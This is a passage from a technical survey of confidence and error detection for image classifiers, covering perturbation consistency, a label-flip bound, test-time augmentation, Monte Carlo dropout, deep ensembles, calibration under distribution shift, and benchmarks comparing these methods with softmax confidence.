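| Contrast × 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The size of a change to the pixels poorly predicts its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression shifted the pixel values about half as much as brightening did but changed nearly eight times as many predictions.

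The zero for rotation on OCTMNIST arose because the rotation left the images unchanged, so it doesn't show that the networks were robust. These scans are 28 pixels wide, so a rotation of 2° moves every pixel by less than half a pixel width horizontally and vertically, and rounding to the nearest pixel restores the original image. In an early version of *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had a more serious problem of this kind. They draw the same data as a chart in eight styles, which guarantees that the right answer stays the same, but a software fault drew every chart with the same plotting library, and the study's main comparison was reversed. Measuring how much each operator changes the pixels reveals such faults.

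Researchers also need to check whether an operator preserves the right answer. Kalita and Singh asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to classify 360 altered photographs without seeing their labels. It named the original class every time. They did not repeat the check with people or on the retinal scans.

A stability rule that rejects an answer after any disagreement gets stricter as the number of altered copies grows. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 copies of each image, each with a mild change such as a shift of a few pixels, and asked several vision-language models questions about them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on only 7% of the altered copies, but it did so at least once for 36% of the images. The rule would send all of those images to the fallback.

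A more accurate model can be less stable. In Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), *Same Answer, Different Representations*, the larger of two Gemma-3 models was right more often than the smaller one (53% against 47%), but at least one change to the input altered its answer on 67% of images, against 47% for the smaller model. Some of these changes placed misleading text over the image, which is a harsher test than a small shift.

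In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the slices in brain scans from 90 patients with one of two kinds of tumour. GPT-5.4 changed 6% of its diagnoses on one type of scan and 14% on another. MedGemma-27B, a model adapted for medicine, changed 24% and 49%. Such rates show that a model is fragile, but not whether the answers that change are the wrong ones.

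### When a label can flip

A short derivation shows what a flip reveals about the original output. Let m be the margin on the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes that an operator causes in the logits. For the label to flip, some rival class must catch up with the winner. The rival starts at least m behind, so the winner's fall and the rival's rise must together make up at least m:

m ≤ |Δ_winner| + |Δ_rival|

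For any two positive numbers a and b, the sum a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), because 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² equals (a − b)², which is never negative. Taking a and b as the two changes above, √(a² + b²) is at most ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared logit changes. A label can therefore flip only if

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

Suppose the logits are 5 and 2, and an operator changes them by −0.8 and +1.0. The new logits are 4.2 and 3.0, so the margin shrinks from 3 to 1.2 and the label stays the same. The size of the logit change is √(0.64 + 1.00), or 1.28, and √2 times that is 1.81. Since the original margin of 3 is larger, no logit change of this size could have flipped the label.

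With logits of 3.5 and 2, the margin is 1.5 and the same change gives 2.7 and 3.0, so the label flips. But a margin below 1.81 does not guarantee a flip, because changes of +0.8 and −1.0 would increase the margin from 1.5 to 3.3.

The inequality holds for every classifier that picks the class with the largest logit, and for every operator. Kalita and Singh also show that the factor √2 cannot be smaller. The bound is exact when the winning logit falls by as much as the rival logit rises and the other logits do not change.

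### Why disagreement can be redundant

Whether a label flips depends on the original logits and on how the operator changes them. A single run already gives the original logits, so disagreement can add information only through the changes. This helps only if the operators change the logits differently for right and wrong answers that have the same original logits.

Suppose a network assigns the same logits to 100 images and classifies 80 of them correctly. If blurring the images flips 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 24 of the 30 flipped answers were originally right. That is still 80%, so flipping doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If blurring instead flips 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 8 of the 20 flipped answers were originally right, or 40%. Of the 80 answers that didn't flip, 72 were right, or 90%.

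Kalita and Singh prove the general version. If the logit changes are independent of correctness once the original logits are fixed, then knowing LS and CD in addition to those logits does not change the probability that the answer is right. No score computed from all three can then have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits alone. MSP is not necessarily that best score, so a consistency score could still outperform MSP by compensating for its faults.

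To test the condition, they sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the logit change separated right from wrong answers within a group. The average AUROC was 0.515, which is close to guessing, and LS reached 0.535. Most of the images that flip have small margins, so ranking by margin already marks them as doubtful.

### Results on ordinary images

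Kalita and Singh compared the scores in 201 evaluations, running each combination of network and dataset with three random seeds. These are the average AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones on unaltered images:

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | LS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen weights | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers, frozen weights | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
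| CIFAR-10 networks trained throughout | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 networks of varied design, frozen weights | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score ranked errors less well than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, it was worse by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). Computing the score requires seven runs per image instead of one, and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long.

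LS does badly partly because six operators allow only seven values, and every image that keeps its label under all six ties for the highest score. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where confident errors occur, LS had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin. Combining LS with MSP and the margin raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

Making the operators stronger did not help either. Kalita and Singh applied all six at five strengths, and the AUROC of the consistency score for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest. A likely reason is that strong changes also flip many correct answers.

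Wani and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-VL-2B support the same conclusion. Shifting the images by a few pixels turned 4% of the model's right answers into wrong ones and 6% of its wrong answers into right ones. About 94% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so most errors would not show up as a switch to the right answer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues report that stable answers are far more likely to be right than unstable ones. The two findings are compatible because answers with wide margins tend to be both stable and right, so stability can be a good indicator of correctness and still add nothing to a score that takes less compute. Stability may be more useful where that other score is unavailable. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the stability of small open models predicts which answers of much larger closed models are right.

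### Averaging over altered copies

Averaging did better than measuring disagreement. Kalita and Singh averaged the outputs for mirrored copies and copies shifted by two pixels. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained throughout, the average confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. For the 13 varied networks, the two scores tied at 0.865. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the estimate of how likely each class is, whereas agreement is only a second, noisier measure of the same quantity.

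Bahat and Shakhnarovich had found gains on every dataset they tried. For each image, they kept the network's original answer and used the average probability of that class as its confidence. One network misclassified 10.4% of a set of house-number images. With the error rate among accepted answers held to 1%, it could answer 17% of the images using MSP and 56% using the average. With a stronger network on ImageNet, coverage at the same error rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points.

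An alteration seems to be less informative if the network was trained on it. Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared two networks on STL-10, only one of which was trained on mirrored images. Averaging each image with its mirror image improved the ranking by 0.3 points out of 100 for that network and by 1.4 points for the other.

Unfamiliar alterations can also greatly reduce accuracy when the average is used to choose the answer. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested four networks on three sets of medical images, averaging over 50 copies with random flips, rotations, crops and changes in colour and sharpness. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a ResNet on tissue images. The only improvement was 1.6 percentage points, for the same design on skin lesions.

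Medeiros attributes the damage mainly to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using averages recorded during training. The networks had trained on unaltered images, so those averages did not fit the altered ones. Using more altered copies undid only part of the damage, because the copies tended to shift the outputs in the same direction. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, which makes a rotation or crop relatively severe. Networks trained on such alterations may be much less vulnerable.

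Bahat and Shakhnarovich keep the original answer and use the average only as its confidence. This avoids the loss of accuracy but does not guarantee a good confidence score. In Medeiros's tests, averaging cut the ECE of the skin-lesion ResNet from 0.196 to 0.039 but raised that of a small network for blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136. Finding out whether averaging will improve or worsen a network's confidence scores requires labelled cases.

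Averaging can also shrink the sets of possible answers that split-conformal calibration produces. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that sets shrank by 14% on average under distribution shift, with no loss of coverage. The method learns from labelled data how to combine the altered copies, and calibrates the sets on separate cases.

### Agreement on redrawn charts

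Disagreement did add information in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment. They asked three vision-language models questions about 1,050 datasets, each charted in eight styles. The final answer was the most common one or, for numerical questions, the median. They then compared two predictors of whether it was right: the share of the eight answers that agreed and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

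| Model | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.771 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.875 | 0.907 |

The difference for the 3B model could be due to chance. Combining the two scores beat using token probability alone on all three models, so agreement provided information that the token probabilities lacked. Agreement across styles also beat, by 0.06 to 0.16, agreement among eight answers sampled for a single drawing.

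The result may differ from Kalita and Singh's because the inputs were changed in different ways. Most of the disagreement came from switching the plotting library, which redraws the whole chart, while most of the other style changes had no clear effect. A two-degree rotation is a much weaker test. The baselines also differ, one being a vision-language model's token probability and the other a classifier's MSP. The charts were synthetic and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is unclear whether the advantage extends to real charts or newer models.

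### Noise and deliberate attacks

If the redundancy argument is right, consistency should help when something has corrupted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. Over all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than MSP (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The networks were also most overconfident on noise, where their average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy.

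Blurring was the most useful operator under noise. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if the noise produced the answer, the answer is likely to change. Two noisy images with the same logits can respond differently to blurring, which is why disagreement can add information beyond the logits.

A system rarely knows in advance which corruption it will meet. On blurred images, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin, so switching to it everywhere would help in some conditions and hurt in others. Kalita and Singh therefore trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Its gain on noisy images depended on the labelled examples it had learned from:

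| Labelled examples used for training | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

The extra information lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when the combined model was tested on blur without having trained on it. The benefit did not carry over to unseen kinds of shift, for which a designer has no labelled cases.

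The advantage was larger for deliberate attacks. Kalita and Singh altered images to cause wrong answers, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates clean images from attacked ones. Feature movement is how far the network's internal features move under the same six operators.

| Score | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps |
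|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Feature movement | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

MSP falls far below 0.5 because attacked images get higher confidence than clean ones. A system could in principle treat extreme confidence as a warning, but an attacker could then aim for lower confidence. Consistency works because the wrong answer depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which mild operators disturb. Feature movement works even better but requires access to the network's internals.

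The attacker in these tests did not know about the check. An attacker who knows about it can also make the altered image stable, so that the consistency score fails to detect it. Meeting both aims is harder, and far fewer attacks succeed in changing the answer. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the check makes a network secure.

### A certificate that the label will not flip

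The flip inequality can also show that a prediction would survive the operators without running them on that image. If the margin is larger than √2 times any logit change the operators are likely to cause, the label is safe. Kalita and Singh use split-conformal calibration to find a suitable cut-off:

1. Run the operators on n calibration images, and for each one compute √2 · ‖Δ‖ for the operator that changes the logits most.
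2. Choose an accepted risk β, sort the values, and take the one at position (1 − β)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is larger than that value.

With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, the cut-off is the 951st smallest value. If that value is 4, a sign with a margin of 5 gets a certificate, but one with a margin of 3 doesn't.

By the inequality, the prediction for a certified image can flip only if the image's value of √2 · ‖Δ‖ is above the cut-off. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the chance of that is at most β. Calibration uses only logits, so it needs no labels, and each new image needs only one run of the network.

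Averages over 84 evaluations of frozen networks were:

| β | Images certified | Certified but flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The share of images that were certified and still flipped stayed below β in every evaluation. It was usually far below, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the whole logit change goes into closing the gap between two classes. Allowing for the worst case also meant that fewer images could be certified. At β = 0.05, the certificate covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for vision transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. A cut-off set on clean images certified fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

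The certificate guarantees stability under the chosen operators, not correctness. Certified answers were right more often because they had wide margins, and a plain threshold on the margin would select the same images. Anyone who needs a limit on the error rate still has to set that threshold using labelled cases.

### Stable but wrong

A network can give the same answer under every operator and still be wrong. The frozen ResNet-18 classified only 62.9% of the retinal scans in OCTMNIST correctly, but its predictions stayed the same under 91.3% of the alterations. To describe such cases, Kalita and Singh subtract the average consistency score from the accuracy. The ResNet's average score was 0.930, so the difference was −0.301, compared with −0.058 for the same design on CIFAR-10.

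One possible explanation is that features learned from everyday photographs are unsuitable for retinal scans. To test this, Kalita and Singh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the scans. It was more accurate (75.3%), but the gap was still −0.206. Earlier in training, when its accuracy was about the same as the frozen network's, its gap was no better. Unsuitable features may contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation.

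Part of the gap comes from a change in class frequencies. In the training set, 47.2% of the scans are normal and only 8.0% show drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test set, each of the four classes makes up a quarter of the scans. The frozen ResNet had learned that drusen are rare, and it recognized only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong answers on these scans were as stable as its other answers, since a slight blur doesn't change a bias toward common classes.

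If the class frequencies in use are known, a simple correction adds to each class's logit

log(frequency in use / frequency in training)

For drusen this is log(0.25/0.08), or +1.14, and for normal scans it is log(0.25/0.472), or −0.64. The correction therefore raises drusen by 1.78 relative to normal. Across all the convolutional networks tested on OCTMNIST, it raised the share of drusen recognized from 14% to 53% and reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. Estimating the new frequencies from unlabelled scans reduced the gap only to −0.224.

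Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and testing on equal numbers of every class. The network recognized only 9% of the birds and cats, but its predictions for them did not change under 82% of the alterations. The gap grew from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting for the class frequencies reduced it to −0.083. On the retinal scans, more than half of the gap remains unexplained.

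Khanbayov and Kurban show that unanimous answers are most likely to mislead when a model's errors concentrate on one wrong answer. If the errors scatter over many different answers, no single wrong answer can win a large share of the votes. For example, if the most common wrong answer never gets more than half of the wrong votes, it can't exceed 50% of all votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. But if all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, even complete agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. On the charts that the models got wrong, the most common wrong answer typically received two thirds to three quarters of the wrong votes.

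Training a model to agree with itself makes this worse. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, without the correct answers. In all five attempts, the model agreed with itself more on chart types left out of training, but its accuracy on them fell by 10 to 27 percentage points.

An answer may also be stable because it hardly depends on the relevant part of the image. Khoramfar and colleagues tested for this by removing every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models could answer "unsure", but in the worst case they still named one of the two tumours for 76% of patients. Changes that should alter the answer can therefore reveal errors that harmless changes miss.

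## Perturbing or replicating the network

The same weights process every altered version of an image, so a mistake built into them can survive all the alterations. An alternative is to keep the image fixed and vary the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts each time, and a deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Both take several times as much computation as a single run. On ordinary data, they often separate errors from correct answers no better than the MSP of one network. But ensembles make fewer errors, and their confidence usually stays closer to their accuracy under distribution shift.

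### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that discourages a network from memorizing its examples. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. People normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

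1. Start with a network that used dropout in training.
2. Run it T times on the same image, switching off a new random selection of units each time.
3. Average the T softmax outputs. The class with the highest average is the answer, and that average can serve as its confidence.
4. Measure how much the T outputs differ, for instance by their variance.

If three runs give "limit 80" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, the averaged confidence is 0.80, lower than the 0.95 from the first run alone.

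Gal and Ghahramani tried this on a handwritten 1 that they rotated in steps. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. Where it answered 5, the softmax values from 100 runs could cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single run could therefore have given a wrong answer a softmax value near 1.

They used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate. The method needs no extra storage, and no new training if the network already uses dropout. The runs are independent, so hardware that can process them in parallel may take no longer than it would for one.

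Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference for a certain statistical model. Bayesian inference replaces a single set of weights with a probability distribution over all the sets that could explain the training data, so each run with dropout amounts to drawing one plausible network. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) argue that a sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, but designers often fix the share of dropped units without reference to it. They find it more plausible to see the runs as an ensemble of networks that share their weights.

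### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues went on to study ensembles whose members share no weights:

1. Create M networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, presenting the examples in a different random order.
3. Run all M networks on a new image and average their softmax outputs.
4. Measure how much the outputs differ.

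They recommend five networks. They also tried the older practice of training each network on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results were worse.

Different starting weights alone produce different networks because the training loss has many low points, and each network settles into its own. But dropout runs all come from one trained network. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives this difference as a reason for preferring ensembles in an astronomical task, and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the ensemble members' probabilities.

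On ImageNet, most of the benefit came from the first few networks, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report:

| Networks | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage. Dropout requires no extra training or storage, but it usually needs more runs per input. Henne and colleagues got good results from 5 ensemble members and slightly better ones from 7, while dropout needed 10 to 20 runs and still improved a little up to 100.

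### Splitting doubt from disagreement

The average of several outputs doesn't show whether the networks disagree or share the same doubt. Entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, can separate the two. With two classes and a probability p for one of them, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For M members with probabilities pₘ and an average of p̄, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, write the split as

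H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

The sum is the average entropy of the members, and D is the entropy that comes from their disagreement. Suppose four networks have to decide between "limit 80" and "limit 30":

| Probabilities of "limit 80" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

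Average member entropy is usually interpreted as data uncertainty, and disagreement as model uncertainty. The four networks at 0.5 may have been given a sign too blurred to read, while the other four may have learned conflicting rules that more training examples might reconcile. The difference matters when choosing which images to label next. For a car deciding whether to act, both answers are no more reliable than chance, and a monitor that measured only disagreement would accept the answer for the blurred sign.

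Bernardino and Aparicio measured this loss in simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members. They calculated the share of an ensemble's errors that a reviewer would find by checking the 10% of cases that a score ranks as most doubtful. In all 40 settings, this share was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with disagreement alone than with total entropy. A score that also accounted for the scatter of the members' logits gained at most 3.7 points over total entropy.

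Adding members to the ensemble did not make disagreement more useful. In the setting where the scatter varied most between cases, disagreement's shortfall grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50. Averaging over many members removes most of their individual noise, so the amount of noise gives little information about whether the average is wrong. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, in their model, this extra information shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of members. The proof covers ensembles that average logits, whereas the simulated ensembles average probabilities. Neither the proof nor the simulations involve a trained network.

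Jaeger and colleagues compared the two parts on real networks, using 50 dropout runs per image. Average member entropy was generally the better guide to errors on ordinary test images, as the usual interpretation predicts. But disagreement was not the better guide under distribution shift, where model uncertainty should matter most. They conclude that they could not distinguish the two types of uncertainty by their practical benefits.

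### Why the members share errors

On ImageNet, the errors of ensemble members are far from independent. If five networks were each wrong on 22.2% of images and their errors were independent, three or more would be wrong together on only 7.6% of images, so a majority vote would be wrong at most that often. The real ensemble of five, which averages probabilities instead of counting votes, was wrong on 19.1%, so most of the errors must fall on the same images.

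Some of those images are hard for any network, or have the wrong label. Networks may misread others because of a misleading pattern in the training data, which new starting weights do not remove. If nearly all the training photographs of "limit 30" signs come from towns, every member can learn to use houses as a clue, and all of them may then misread a 30 sign in open country.

Bernardino and Aparicio model each ensemble member's logit as the sum of a correct value, an error common to all members and an individual error. Individual errors average out as the ensemble grows, but the common error stays. In their main setting, the correct value is 1 in favour of the right class and the common error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the common error alone is large enough to reverse the answer in about 2.3% of cases. If the individual errors are small, the members will agree on many of these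 wrong answers.

### The Fraunhofer benchmark

In 2020, Henne and colleagues at Fraunhofer compared five ways of getting a confidence score:

- Softmax, from a single run.
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 runs.
- A deep ensemble of seven networks.
- Learned confidence, where an extra output learns to predict how far to trust the answer. During training, the network can get hints about the right answer by lowering this output, but it pays a penalty for doing so.
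- Evidential deep learning, where a single run estimates how much evidence there is for each class.

They tested these on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each method, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and plotted the remaining accuracy rate (certain and right) against the remaining error rate (certain but wrong).

The ensemble had the best curves on all three datasets. Errors were easiest to remove on the digits, where the remaining error rate could fall from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss of remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, acting on every answer gave a remaining error rate of almost 12% and a remaining accuracy rate of about 88%. Lowering the remaining error rate to 2% reduced the remaining accuracy rate to 75%.

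On traffic signs, softmax was surprisingly close to dropout and learned confidence, but even the strictest threshold Henne and colleagues tried left it with more confident errors than the other methods. They excluded evidential deep learning from this comparison because it did not work reasonably well on the signs.

Most of these results come from a small network with six layers. When Henne and colleagues applied dropout to VGG16, a larger network, the 100 outputs for each image were almost identical on all three datasets, and adding more dropout layers did not change that. They suspect that VGG16 had learned many redundant paths to the same answer, so switching off some units made little difference. In such a network, 100 runs with dropout give nearly the same score as one. Comparing the outputs on a few known errors would reveal the problem before anyone relies on the method.

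The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, and its comparison was not entirely even. Learned confidence used VGG16, where it worked better, while the other methods used the small network. The remaining error rate also depends on how many errors a network makes in the first place, so the ensemble's lead may come partly from better answers rather than better confidence scores.

### Calibration as shift grows

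Henne and colleagues tested on images similar to the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, had already tested on distorted images. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensembles had ten members and dropout used 128 runs. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the distorted test sets.

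| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, and its lower-quartile calibration error on CIFAR-10 was better than the ensemble's (0.022 against 0.031). It fell well behind under strong distortion because the temperature that suited clean images was too low for distorted ones. The ensemble's advantage was largest under strong distortion. Averaging its members' predictions reduces confidence most where they disagree, and distortion tends to make them disagree more.

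Restricting dropout to the units just before the last layer takes less compute, because most of the network runs once and only the final step is repeated. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, this method had a median ECE of 0.136, slightly worse than plain softmax.

Dropout did better than the ensemble when Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on online advertisements. They simulated change over time by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085. The ensemble's was 0.100, about the same as an uncorrected network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised the network's ECE to 0.113.

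One test used DNA from 10 classes of bacteria that the networks had been trained on and 60 that they had never seen. Even the ensemble, which did best, was right in fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

An ensemble has more weights than a single network, which might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in single networks, and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. However, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy. In these experiments, a larger network could reproduce the ensemble's benefits under shift, and the variety among members did not meaningfully contribute to them. Both results can be right, because doubling the filters did not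 improve accuracy under strong distortion, so the first experiment did not test whether a single network as accurate as the ensemble would also be as well calibrated.

### The case for plain softmax

A system that only accepts or rejects answers needs good ranking, which is different from good calibration. The strongest evidence against the methods that need more computation comes from the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. They noticed that four research communities were all trying to catch a classifier's errors but tested their methods separately and with different measures. Some tested only on ordinary images, while others tested only whether a score could recognize images from new classes, regardless of whether the classifier labeled images from familiar classes correctly.

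The benchmark put methods from all four communities through the same tests. It used six image collections, including photographs from wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue, and four sources of failure:

- ordinary test images, on which every classifier makes some errors
- corrupted images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths
- new varieties of a known class, such as a breed of ape missing from the training set
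- images of entirely new classes.

Jaeger and colleagues scored each method by the area under its risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and a method can improve either by ranking errors better or by making fewer of them. They ran the tests on convolutional networks and on vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. Here are some of the results, including those for ConfidNet, an additional network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class:

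| Images | Network | MSP, one run | MSP, average of 50 dropout runs | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Convolutional | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| Wildlife cameras | Convolutional | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Tissue | Convolutional | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Transformer | 1.0% | 1.8% | not tested |
| Tissue, shifted | Transformer | 6.3% | 30.4% | not tested |

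No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of failures. ConfidNet, for example, was better on tissue images but far worse on wildlife photographs. Methods designed to detect new classes did best when the new images were very different from the training set, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They were usually worse than softmax on corrupted images and new varieties of known classes.

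Jaeger and colleagues count the softmax average over dropout runs as one of their softmax baselines. It often beat a single run on the convolutional networks, so the result does not show that dropout is useless, although dropout could do great harm on the transformers. The result also does not cover deep ensembles, which Jaeger and colleagues did not test.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, included ensembles when they compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, ranging from chest X-rays to retinal photographs. They took several of the scores from the same trained network and used AUROC to measure how well each score ranked predictions, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

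Again, no method consistently beat softmax. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks, rising from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal scans and from 83.8% to 85.3% on slides of colon tissue, but they were not consistently better at ranking the errors that remained. Repeating the main comparisons with two other network designs gave the same result. Softmax's AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a threshold that rejected 20% of the right answers still let many wrong ones through.

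### A warning about rounding

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many studies may have underrated softmax because of a rounding error. Computers usually store softmax values as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. With two classes, a margin of 17 or more gives a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Answers with margins of 18 and 30 then get the same confidence, so confidence can't rank them.

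Rounding had the largest effect on vision transformers, which have high confidence. For the one trained on CIFAR-10, rounding at 32 bits affected 82% of the scores and lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. At 16 bits, which some people use to save storage, the AUROC fell to 0.69. The classifier gave the same answers at each precision.

Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax raises the limit to a margin of about 37. Dividing the logits by a temperature first also helps, because it shrinks the margins. Without the conversion, a score that needs more compute can look better than softmax only because it avoids the rounding.

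### Wrong in value, right in order

Softmax confidence can rank errors well even when it is far too high, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, compressing a classifier's calibrated scores into the range from 0.9 to 1 raised its ECE from 0.02 to 0.45 but left its AUROC at 0.82.

A method can therefore greatly improve calibration without improving ranking. This explains how Ovadia and colleagues could find a clear advantage for ensembles while Bernhardt and colleagues found none.

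Overconfidence harms the ranking of answers when it affects some cases more than others. Suppose a network sees 1,000 clear images and 1,000 foggy ones, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 95% of the clear images but only 60% of the foggy ones, so it makes 450 errors, and no confidence threshold can separate them from the correct answers. Suppose an ensemble is just as accurate, but disagreement among its members lowers its confidence on the foggy images to 0.65. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects all the foggy images and leaves 50 errors. An evaluation that scored clear and foggy images separately would miss this improvement, because neither method ranks the answers within either group. Real systems receive such mixtures, so a designer should test on one that resembles actual use.

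### Recent comparisons

The benchmarks from 2019 to 2022 used networks that are now old, but work from 2026 supports a similar conclusion. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still uses MSP as the standard baseline for predicting errors, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes it as strong but unreliable where the network is overconfident.

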